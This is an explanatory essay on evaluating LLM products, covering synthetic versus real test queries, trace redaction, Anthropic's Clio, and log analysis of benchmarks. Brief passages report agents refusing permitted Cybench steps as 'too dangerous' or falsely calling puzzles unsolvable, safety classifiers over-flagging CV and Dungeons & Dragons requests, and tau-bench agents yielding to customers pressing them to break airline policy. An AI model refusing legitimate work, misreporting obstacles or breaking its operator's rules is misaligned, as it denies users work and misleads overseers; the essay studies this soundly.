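Researchers have recently compared the two for three products. Ventirozos, Armitage and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?*, studied searches on Autotrader, a British car marketplace. Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, studied a chatbot for students at Warsaw University of Technology, and Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *The Coverage Illusion*, studied the Danish national encyclopedia. In all three, models wrote much longer requests than people did:

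| Product | Synthetic requests | Real requests | Average length, synthetic | Average length, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car marketplace | 118,098 | 15,304 | 17.6 words | 4.8 words |
| University chatbot | 1,851 | 322 | 15.7 words | 6.8 words |
| Encyclopedia | 3,000 | 1,000 | 10–20 words | 7 words |

Synthetic questions also cover different subjects from real ones. At a faculty in Warsaw, Google's Gemini Notebook wrote questions from the faculty's web pages and documents, and 89 students listed questions they had recently needed answered. Class schedules made up 27% of the students' questions but 8% of the synthetic ones, and the academic calendar made up 7.5% of the students' questions but none of the synthetic ones. Kucia and Gawlik also found that no single page answered 49% of the students' questions, because they needed live data or personal details or were too ambiguous. A model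 that writes questions from documents will rarely produce one that the documents can't answer, so a test built from these questions can't show whether the chatbot declines when it should.

These differences affected the results. The chatbot's search step put the right page among its top five results for 82–90% of the synthetic questions, depending on the configuration, but for only 53–55% of the students' answerable questions. Always returning the five pages that students most often needed would have scored 54.5%, the same as the best configuration on those real questions. The configuration that did best on synthetic questions took eight times as long as the fastest one and was no better on real questions, so a team that relied on the synthetic test would have made its chatbot slower without improving its search.

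Hussain and Nielbo also found that synthetic requests can favour an expensive design, in which an LLM rewrites a query before the encyclopedia's search runs. Rewriting helps when the plain search finds nothing. They report that synthetic queries made this step look necessary over 90% of the time, while only 27.8% of real queries needed it. The gap is probably smaller, because the two figures seem to use different measures. The 27.8% is the share of real queries for which the plain search found no source, and their other results imply that this share was roughly 39% for one synthetic set.

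Better prompts can make the wording of synthetic queries more realistic. Ventirozos and colleagues used nine prompts to have six LLMs write queries from the same kinds of structured car search, such as a make, a maximum price and a mileage limit. The plain prompt produced some of the least varied queries. Asking for a particular sentence form, such as a noun phrase or a fragment, brought the queries closest to real traffic. But the models sometimes left out a condition. LLM judges reviewed 927 synthetic queries that none of the researchers' trained programs had interpreted correctly, and found that 37% misrepresented the intended search. The share was 38–42% for the prompts that specified a sentence form and 28% for one that specified only a personality. These were the hardest queries, so the overall error rate should be lower.

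Asking people to write test requests doesn't solve the problem either. Volunteers who wrote car searches from a description of a buyer averaged 15.0 words, and those who wrote freely averaged 9.5, still about twice the length of real searches. The students' questions may instead be too short, because people may write less in a survey than they would to a chatbot.

All three products answer searches or short questions, so the gap in length may not carry over to an assistant that handles long complaints. However, *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) found a similar difference in content. In three of its four datasets, synthetic questions were generally more specific and technical than human ones.

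Kucia and Gawlik recommend collecting 50 to 100 questions from intended users before launch and comparing them with the synthetic set. The team can also give the collected questions to a model as examples when it generates more questions.

### Conversations that the developers may not read

When real conversations exist but are sensitive, *AI Evals* recommends first looking for some that the team may read, for example because a customer or test users agree to share them. The next best options are, in order, reviews by experts who already have access, redacted or edited traces, and synthetic data.

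Developers can read complete traces from users who consent, but those users may differ from the ones who refuse. Suppose 10% of the clinic's conversations are about sexual health. If 5% of those patients agree to share, compared with 25% of the others, the topic will make up about 2% of the shared conversations. The clinic can correct for this by weighting the shared conversations if its software counts the topics of all conversations without showing the text. Weighting won't help if, within a topic, the patients who agree have simpler problems.

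Clinicians who may read the conversations can do the open coding themselves. *AI Evals* suggests making this part of their normal work. For example, an AI medical research assistant could show the evidence for each claim, so that clinicians can correct individual claims as they use the assistant. These corrections are more informative than asking whether the whole answer was helpful, but the clinic's rules still determine which ones the team may store. A clinician could also describe a failure in general terms, such as "gave an adult dose to a parent asking about a young child", and a developer could recreate it with an invented family. This gives the developer a usable test, but they may not be able to find the cause of the failure without the original trace.

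### Redaction and what it misses

Redaction removes personal details before other people see a trace. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) points out that personal data in a prompt also reaches the model's provider, the application's logs and monitoring software, so it tests redacting prompts before the model receives them.

Redaction software often misses something. In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026), a study of legal case files, Microsoft's Presidio missed at least one name in 71.3% of cases, OpenAI's Privacy Filter in 66.6%, and a tool that used GPT-5.4 in 22.8%. The study's own redaction tool did better. Long files give software more chances to miss a name, so these figures look worse than its accuracy on each name. If a program catches 95% of names and a file contains 20, it will miss at least one in 64% of files. Short chats contain fewer names, but software misses some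 there too. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) found 159 names that Presidio had left in tutoring transcripts.

A tool that removes more of the identifying details in a text can also delete too much else. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) tested tools on notes about children with cancer. Simple text patterns caught 57% of the identifying details, and 96% of what they removed was identifying. Adding general software for recognising names raised the share caught to 77%, but only 34% of the removals were then correct, because the software labelled medicines, diagnoses and parts of the body as names. LLMs did better, though the number of wrong removals varied. DeepSeek V3.2 caught 98% of the details with 2,264 wrong removals, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught a similar share with 679.

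Redaction software can wrongly remove information a reviewer needs. If it deletes the name of a medicine, the reviewer can't tell whether the clinic's assistant recommended the wrong one. In *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025), physicians found that 89 of 500 redactions by Llama-3.3 in one dataset changed clinically relevant information, and they rated the impact of 67 of those as high.

Removing personal details can hide a failure, even when it is done correctly. If the assistant gives one patient another patient's results and the software replaces both names with "[NAME]", the trace looks normal. Consistent placeholders, such as "[NAME 1]" and "[NAME 2]", would keep the mistake visible. The clinic could also shift all the dates in a trace by the same number of days, so that a reviewer can still see that an appointment came too late. Someone allowed to read the originals should compare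 a sample of them with the edited traces to check for remaining personal details and hidden failures.

### Clio: summaries instead of conversations

Anthropic took another approach with Clio (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024), a system that lets staff study how people use Claude without reading their conversations. A model reads each conversation and answers set questions, such as what the user wanted, leaving out private details. Software groups similar answers, and a model writes a title and summary for each group. Clio discards groups with too few conversations or accounts, and another model removes any whose summary still contains private information. Staff see the remaining groups on a map or in a hierarchy. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

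To test Clio's accuracy, Anthropic generated 19,476 synthetic conversations on known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Synthetic conversations written to fit a category are probably easier to sort than real ones, so the 94% figure may overstate Clio's accuracy on real traffic. In a privacy test on 5,000 real conversations, none of the final groups contained private information.

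Clio has also helped to find errors in Anthropic's safety classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues compared how often the classifiers flagged each group of conversations with how concerning a model judged the group to be. They found that the classifiers were wrongly flagging requests for help with CVs and conversations about Dungeons & Dragons. A clinic could compare the results of its own automatic checks in the same way and ask clinicians to read conversations in the groups where the results differ. For its safety work, Anthropic switches off Clio's minimum group sizes and final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can read flagged conversations.

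Later systems have tried to give stronger guarantees. *Urania* (2025) presents a similar system with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can affect what the system publishes. In its basic form, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set of possible results S,

P(result from D is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(result from D′ is in S)

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026) reports that Google has since used Urania to study requests for image generation and editing. Clio has no differential privacy guarantee. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) concluded from tests on a local copy of Clio that its layers of protection are not sufficient.

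Anthropic has renamed Clio "Anthropic Insights" and opened it to some outsiders. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a trial in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR each studied about 250,000 conversations using only summaries. Privacy researchers at Imperial College London tried for two weeks to identify users from the results and failed. They did link one group to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group sizes substantially.

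### What summaries lose for error analysis

Minimum group sizes protect privacy by removing small groups, which are where a rare, serious failure would appear. If the clinic handles 10,000 conversations a month and its system discards groups of fewer than 50, a dangerous dosing mistake in 20 conversations would never get its own group. Differential privacy has the same drawback, because a result that depends on a handful of conversations can't appear reliably without revealing something about them.

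Summaries also leave out the steps that error analysis examines. A group called "patients rescheduling appointments" could contain both true and false confirmations. The team could add a question about whether each confirmation matched the tool's result, but only if it already suspected the problem. Because nobody reads the outputs, the team also misses any new criteria it would have developed by reading them, the process known as criteria drift.

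If a team asks Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however minor, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026). The summaries can then exaggerate the problem, for instance by describing agreement with the user as "uncritical sycophancy". Anthropic recommends always allowing an answer such as "nothing notable". It also says its published accuracy figures cover only conversation topics, so they don't apply to judgements of the model's behaviour.

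Such mistakes are hard to notice when nobody can check the conversations. The outside teams first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could read the original conversations. Anthropic reports that some questions that worked there gave misleading categories on Claude's traffic. Anthropic withheld all results from one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected the wording had caused misleading descriptions.

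Group sizes are also poor estimates of prevalence. Two runs on the same data produce different groups, and each conversation goes into only one group, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover several topics. Anthropic recommends fixed categories for counting.

Synthetic inputs don't show how often users ask about each topic, but a model can estimate this by sorting real conversations into fixed categories. If it puts 60% of the clinic's conversations under appointments and 5% under medicines, the developers can write synthetic requests on each topic and weight the results by those shares. A clinician can then label 100 random real conversations to check whether the weighted failure rate is close to the real one.

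## Does error analysis improve applications?

The available evidence can't show how much error analysis improves a product, because none of it compares teams that do error analysis with similar teams that don't. The most direct test would be a trial that followed both groups for a few months and measured how much their products improved. The closest evidence is one related experiment, interviews and a survey of people who build LLM products, and cases told by the people involved.

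### What a proper trial would need

In the randomised experiment by Manglik and colleagues, engineers improved an agent more with one automated failure report than with another. This is the strongest evidence that a better account of failures can lead to a better product, but the experiment didn't test the effect of reading traces.

A trial of error analysis itself would have to be large, because teams differ in skill and in how much room their products have to improve. Suppose error analysis lowers a product's failure rate by 5 percentage points more than the team's usual way of working would, and improvements vary between teams with a standard deviation of 10 points. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, the number of teams in each group would have to be

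n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (10 / 5)² ≈ 63

The comparison teams would need the same number of working hours, since a team with extra time would probably improve its product anyway. Outsiders would also have to measure the failure rates, because a team that learns to notice more failures will report more of them even if its product has improved.

### Ten practices, from vibe checks to office politics

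Interviews can at least show what teams do now and where they get stuck. In *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) report on interviews with 19 practitioners in fields such as healthcare, law and education. Their employers ranged from firms with fewer than five people to large corporations, and most built on existing models instead of training their own. The researchers identified ten practices:

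| Practice | Practitioners | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Informal "vibe checks" | 12 | Trying prompts to see what goes wrong |
| Feedback from users | 17 | Thumbs up or down, or thinking aloud |
| Work with experts | 15 | Lawyers check legal accuracy |
| Automated tests | 13 | Word-overlap scores, LLM judges |
| Turning impressions into criteria | 14 | "Useful" becomes "saves money or improves quality" |
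| Choosing metrics | 14 | One number that managers can follow |
| Making tests reusable | 11 | An internal test platform |
| Agreeing on what to measure | 13 | A meeting to settle what terms mean |
| Documenting methods | 6 | Cards that define each metric |
| Arguing for evaluation | 10 | Asking for money and early involvement |

Some of the informal checks were fairly systematic. The designer of a creative writing assistant ran similar prompts for different characters, asked whether each line sounded like a real person when spoken aloud, and gave it a mark in a large spreadsheet. Another participant identified what he liked and disliked about outputs and turned these observations into criteria. This resembles open coding, except that the inputs came from the developer rather than from a sample of users' conversations.

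van der Maden and colleagues argue that such checks are a necessary response to how LLMs behave, and that researchers should help teams make them more systematic instead of trying to replace them. The interviews support this only in part. They show that many people rely on informal checks and value them, but not that these people build better products than those who use something else.

### Findings that nobody can act on

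The study's main finding is the "results-actionability gap". Of the 19 practitioners, 17 had collected evaluation results but couldn't turn them into improvements. Sometimes the results were too vague. For example, a young Black woman found one team's chatbot patronising, which the developers had not noticed. They took the criticism seriously, but they couldn't tell from it whether to change the tone, the length of the answers or the whole course of the conversation.

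In other cases the result was precise but had too many possible causes. A low score could come from the prompt, the retrieval step, the model, its settings, or a combination of these. One participant asked what her team would do if a measure of how well answers matched their source documents fell to 0.5. The best answer she got was that they would monitor trends, and nobody would say whether a bad score could lead them to withdraw the product.

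Reading traces can help a team find the cause of an error. Suppose a shop's LLM assistant tells customers they have 30 days to return an item, when the policy now says 14. A score shows only that some answers are wrong, but the trace shows which document the assistant retrieved. If it was last year's policy, the team should look at retrieval. If it was the current one, the prompt or the model is more likely to be at fault, and the team can rerun the request with a new prompt and then with another model. The cause of a patronising tone is harder to find, because no single step in the trace is wrong.

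The study doesn't show whether systematic reading would have helped the 17, because it doesn't compare people who did it with people who didn't. It also relies on participants' accounts of their own work. The researchers recruited participants through professional networks, social media and conferences, so 17 out of 19 is not an estimate of how common the gap is among all teams.

### Three remedies

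van der Maden and colleagues propose three remedies, drawn from teams they considered successful and from earlier research.

They advise planning evaluation together with the product. For each component, the team writes down the most likely failure, how it would notice the failure and what it could adjust. One participant starts from outcomes that must not happen, derives requirements from them and links every test to a requirement, so that a failed test shows which requirement the product broke. For the shop, one such requirement would be "never confirm a cancellation that the tool has rejected".

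They also recommend keeping a shared log of observations, meeting for half an hour a week to update the criteria, and asking experts to explain why an output fails. One team said such records had saved it weeks.

Finally, they advise changing one thing at a time and recording the date, the effect and whether the team kept the change. This makes results easier to interpret, but it can miss faults that depend on two components. Suppose the shop's assistant answers 70% of policy questions correctly, and neither a new prompt nor a new retrieval setting changes that rate on its own. Making both changes might still raise it to 85% if the new prompt helps only when the right document is present. Testing all four combinations of the old and new prompts and retrieval settings would reveal this.

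The evidence for these remedies is thin. The participant whose written prompts illustrate good record-keeping also said that his team often threw everything out and started again.

### The Microsoft study

A larger study, *Beyond the Comfort Zone* by Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024), draws on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses at Microsoft. The researchers emailed 12,878 employees, and only 182 of those who replied went on to the questions about LLMs. The response rate was low partly because the researchers deliberately emailed anyone who had contributed to a repository containing LLM code, whether or not they worked on an LLM feature. People with strong views on evaluation may still have been more likely to answer.

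In the survey, 76.6% of respondents reported manual effort in evaluation and 36.3% reported a lack of proper evaluation. Van der Maden and colleagues misquote the first figure as the share of effort that goes into manual testing and the second as the share of teams that have proper evaluation.

Nahar and colleagues list 19 practices that teams were trying. In their survey, 57% of respondents had defined their own metrics with the help of experts, 50.6% had used LLM judges and 36.7% had run A/B tests. For every practice with a satisfaction figure, more than 93% of those who had tried it called it at least somewhat useful. Ratings this uniform can't show which practices work best, and the researchers say they did not rigorously test effectiveness.

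Reading a sample of traces and grouping the failures is not among the 19 practices. Developers at Microsoft often can't do this because they aren't allowed to see commercial customers' conversations. As a partial substitute, one team showed users an LLM judge's rating of an output and asked whether they agreed. The developers could then see where users disagreed with the judge without reading any content, though they still had to guess what had gone wrong.

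### Cases told by the people involved

The most specific claims of success come from teams describing their own work or from their advisers. The best-known example is Nurture Boss, whose assistant became much better at handling dates, but there was no comparison group. Teams whose error analysis didn't help also have less reason to publish.

*Case Study* (Husain, 2026) summarises a talk by Lucas Machado Rocha, who worked on a lesson planner for the Brazilian education nonprofit Nova Escola, and it describes two mistakes. Rocha wrote a rubric before doing any error analysis. The planner never failed on most of the criteria, so the team had spent time labelling data it didn't need. The team also built an eval to check whether the planner gave two learning goals instead of one, which it sometimes did, although the problem needed only a simple fix.

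This supports reading before writing criteria. However, a criterion that every output in the sample meets may still deserve a test if failing it would be serious, as with a lesson plan that includes a dangerous chemistry experiment.

*Eval Theatre* (Steve, 2026), a post on a product manager's blog, retells a case in which knowledge of the subject saved work. Teresa Torres built an AI coach for people who interview customers. It sometimes suggested questions that were too general, such as one about a typical morning. An engineer might have built an LLM judge to detect them, but Torres knew that such questions tend to contain words like "usually", "typically" or "in general". A short piece of code that looked for these words caught nearly everything a human reviewer did.

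### From 42% to 95% on CORE-Bench

There is better evidence that reading records improves measurement. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a December 2025 account from the benchmark's team, reports that Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench rose from 42% to 95%. A new scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions and runs it step by step) raised the score to 78%. Correcting faulty grading and removing an impossible task added the other 17 points.

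The grading fault came from a reasonable precaution. The benchmark's builders had run each task three times and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the next result. The usual formula for three runs is

mean ± 4.30 × s × √(1 + 1/3)

where s is the standard deviation of the three results. Results of 96.1, 96.2 and 96.3 give a range of about 95.7 to 96.7. But if all three runs give exactly the same number, s is zero and so is the width of the range. The grader then rejects an answer that differs only in the last decimal place.

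The grader wrongly failed eight of Opus 4.5's answers, some because of this fault and others because the task allowed more than one valid reading. The ninth faulty task depended on a dataset that was no longer online. Running the benchmark more often would have repeated these errors, but a person could spot them by comparing an answer with the expected one. Many of them hardly mattered when the benchmark was new, because the best agents solved only about 20% of the tasks and rarely got far enough to be marked down unfairly. A product team should check its graders again after moving to a much stronger model.

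The 36-point gain from the scaffold owes less to error analysis. Nicholas Carlini, the Anthropic researcher who found the grading errors, had run the model with Claude Code, and the benchmark's team is unsure why it helped so much. It doesn't help every model. On the public *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.1 scores 51% with the benchmark's own scaffold and 42% with Claude Code.

Checking only the failures can also make a score too high, because each correction can only raise it. Graders also pass some responses that should fail. An earlier version of τ-bench counted some empty responses as successes, so a team should read a sample of passes as well.

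### Half the tasks were faulty

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) argues that pass-or-fail scores can misstate what an agent can do, fail to predict how useful it will be, and hide dangerous actions it takes along the way. Log analysis, the paper's term for the systematic study of an agent's records, is meant to detect all three problems.

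The researchers' main example is τ-bench's airline tasks. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, or that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones. Two LLM judges then used the records to assess whether each failure was the agent's fault, and the researchers checked every task themselves. They found problems in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the expected answer violated the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading.

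Without the faulty tasks, the average pass^5 (the chance of succeeding in all five runs) of 13 models rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. These averages imply a pass^5 of only 1.6% on the faulty half of the test, so removing it was bound to nearly double the average. The more useful result is that half of the tasks were testing something other than the agents. A developer who tried to fix those failures would have been trying to make the agent break the airline's policy or guess what an ambiguous instruction meant.

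The LLM judges needed supervision because they flagged many sound tasks as faulty. Measured against the researchers' own list, GPT-5 caught 23 of the 25 faulty tasks but also flagged 12 of the 25 sound ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 24 and wrongly flagged nine. People also disagreed about which tasks were faulty. A team at Amazon had independently flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which were on the researchers' list, giving a Cohen's kappa of 0.64.

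Kirgis and colleagues also used the records to study a failure that the score does not show. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer presses the agent to break the rules, for instance by granting a refund. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in roughly four times as often. That difference would matter to the shop because customers would soon learn to insist.

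### Seven steps for analysing logs

Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, turn this kind of work into a procedure. The analyst

1. states the purpose of the analysis,
2. gathers the logs into a database and removes incomplete runs,
3. reads some of them,
4. narrows the purpose to a question about signs that can be seen in the logs,
5. builds a scanner, which may be a keyword search or an LLM judge,
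6. checks the scanner against human labels, and
7. uses the results to flag problems or run statistics.

In one example, agents scored unexpectedly low on Cybench, a set of 40 computer-security puzzles. The researchers read some of the low-scoring runs and found that the agents had declined to take certain steps, often calling them too dangerous. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" missed many refusals, so the researchers built an LLM scanner with four categories, from no refusal to complete refusal. While checking its results, they noticed that some agents gave up and claimed the puzzle was unsolvable, so they widened the definition of an indirect refusal to include this.

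The scanner agreed with the human labels 99% of the time across the four categories. That figure is probably somewhat too high, because a single researcher supplied the labels and the team tested the revised scanner on the same labels that had prompted the revision.

As in error analysis, reading comes before the definitions are final. The procedure differs mainly in starting with a question, whereas open coding lets the reviewer record anything that goes wrong. Dubois and colleagues admit that much of what they know comes from informal experiments and anecdotes, and they call for studies that compare methods.

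Both papers draw their main examples from test runs rather than users' conversations, although Dubois and colleagues say most of their steps also suit chatbot logs. A test run has a defined task and usually an expected answer, so a reader can tell whether the score was fair. The two papers are good evidence that reading records makes tests more accurate. A more accurate test should help a team choose better repairs, but neither paper measures whether users get a better product.

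### Is it worth the time?

In *AI Evals*, Husain and Shankar say they have spent 60–80% of development time on error analysis and evaluation in their projects. That includes building and checking any LLM judges, as well as debugging that a team would have to do anyway. Their minimum is half an hour spent reading 20 to 50 outputs after each significant change.

Reading conversations costs about the same however many customers a product has, but the benefit grows with the number of customers. Suppose regular reviews cost the shop $1,000 a month in staff time, and each failed conversation leads to a phone call that costs $5. The reviews pay for themselves if the resulting repairs prevent 200 failures a month. That means cutting the failure rate by only 2 percentage points if the shop has 10,000 conversations a month, but by 40 points if it has 500, which may be more than the assistant's entire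 failure rate. A shop with so few conversations should probably settle for the half-hour version, unless its failures could do serious harm.

Critics of log analysis similarly object that an evaluator with a fixed budget should pay for more test runs instead of having expensive models read long logs. Kirgis and colleagues reply that reading a few logs closely is more valuable than doing additional runs. They don't measure this, but evidence from CORE-Bench supports their claim, at least where the test itself is at fault.

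### Good answers to the wrong problem

A team can also fix every failure it sees and still miss what its users need. Suppose many of the shop's customers return shoes because the size chart is wrong. If the assistant handles each return perfectly, a reviewer may pass all of these conversations, even though the customers would rather have received shoes that fit.

Husain and Shankar advise recording problems that the model didn't cause, which helps here if the reviewer asks why the customer had to write at all. They also suggest reporting surprising ways people use the product. But a reviewer can't tell from a note on one conversation that half of all shoe returns mention the size. The team could find this out by counting customers' requests as well as failures.

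Reviewers may also see a failure where the user sees none. A participant in van der Maden and colleagues' study described watching people try a voice assistant for cars. When the assistant did something only roughly related to the request, the engineers called it a bug, but the user was delighted. Watching and talking to users can correct such mistakes and reveal needs that don't appear in the logs.

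### Can product metrics and A/B tests replace it?

Raindrop, which has a commercial interest in monitoring, argues that measuring a product's quality with evals is as silly as bragging about how many software tests it passes, and that a product should be judged by how it performs in the real world. Li and Goyal (2025), writing for Braintrust, which sells an evaluation platform, reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *A/B testing can't keep up with AI*. They argue that A/B testing is no longer enough and that evals are the future.

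Raindrop is right that only real use can show whether customers benefit. The shop's team could remove all false confirmations and still lose customers. Anthropic likewise says an advantage of A/B tests is that they measure actual outcomes, such as whether users complete their task or come back. The drawbacks it lists are that these tests take days or weeks, cover only changes the team has deployed, and reveal little about why a metric changed.

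A/B tests also need many users when the effect is small. Suppose a repair lowers the share of the shop's conversations that end in a complaint from 3% to 2.5%. An A/B test would need about 17,000 conversations with each version for an 80% chance of detecting this. Collecting them would take more than three months of the shop's entire traffic. If the same repair cuts false confirmations from 9% to 1%, reading a little over 100 conversations from each version would be enough to detect that drop, but the shop would still need the larger test to find out whether customers noticed.

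Ordinary product metrics have a similar weakness. Microsoft's teams track how often users see, try and keep an LLM's suggestion, and how often the model apologises. In the survey by Nahar and colleagues, 30.3% of respondents said such live metrics give weak signals and little insight into output quality. One engineer knew of no signal that showed whether the product was generating good content.

Reading can also help a team decide what to test. Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* reports that only about 12% of the company's A/B tests in general end with a successful change that it ships, although around 64% teach it something valid. Because so few tests lead to a shipped change, an easy way to discard weak ideas beforehand is valuable. Steve reports a related warning from Shankar that teams often run experiments before looking at their data and later discover that the errors weren't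 the ones they had assumed.

### When evaluation becomes a ritual

Steve complains that many teams now run evals without learning anything from them, which he calls "eval theatre". The score rises by 0.03, but no one on the team can interpret the change, and an equal drop wouldn't have changed any decision. This is an impression from a summer of reading, not a survey, but van der Maden and colleagues' participant who had no plan for a score of 0.5 described the same problem.

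Steve suggests four ways to tell whether a set of evals is useful. A team can reintroduce a fault it has already fixed and see whether the score falls. It can also compare the judge's labels with a person's, ask whether an expert helped design the checks, and try to name the last decision that an eval result changed.

Putting back a fault is a good test, but the team should look at the check for that particular failure rather than the overall score. That check ought to fail on nearly every affected case. A fault that affects 3% of cases can lower the overall pass rate by at most 3 percentage points, which chance variation between runs may hide.

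O'Reilly's *Evals Are Not All You Need* adds that a team can't write test cases for inputs it can't predict. This is a reason to read what users actually send.

A team can also review inputs regularly without improving the application. It may meet every week and write careful notes but repair nothing, or present its findings after the company has promised a release date. One of van der Maden and colleagues' participants had seen teams receive findings late and launch with the known faults still in the product. The shop's team could guard against this by recording after each review which repair it will make, who will make it and by when. If several reviews in a row lead to no repairs, the team can use the failure counts to tell whether the assistant has become reliable or the team has stopped acting on what it reads.
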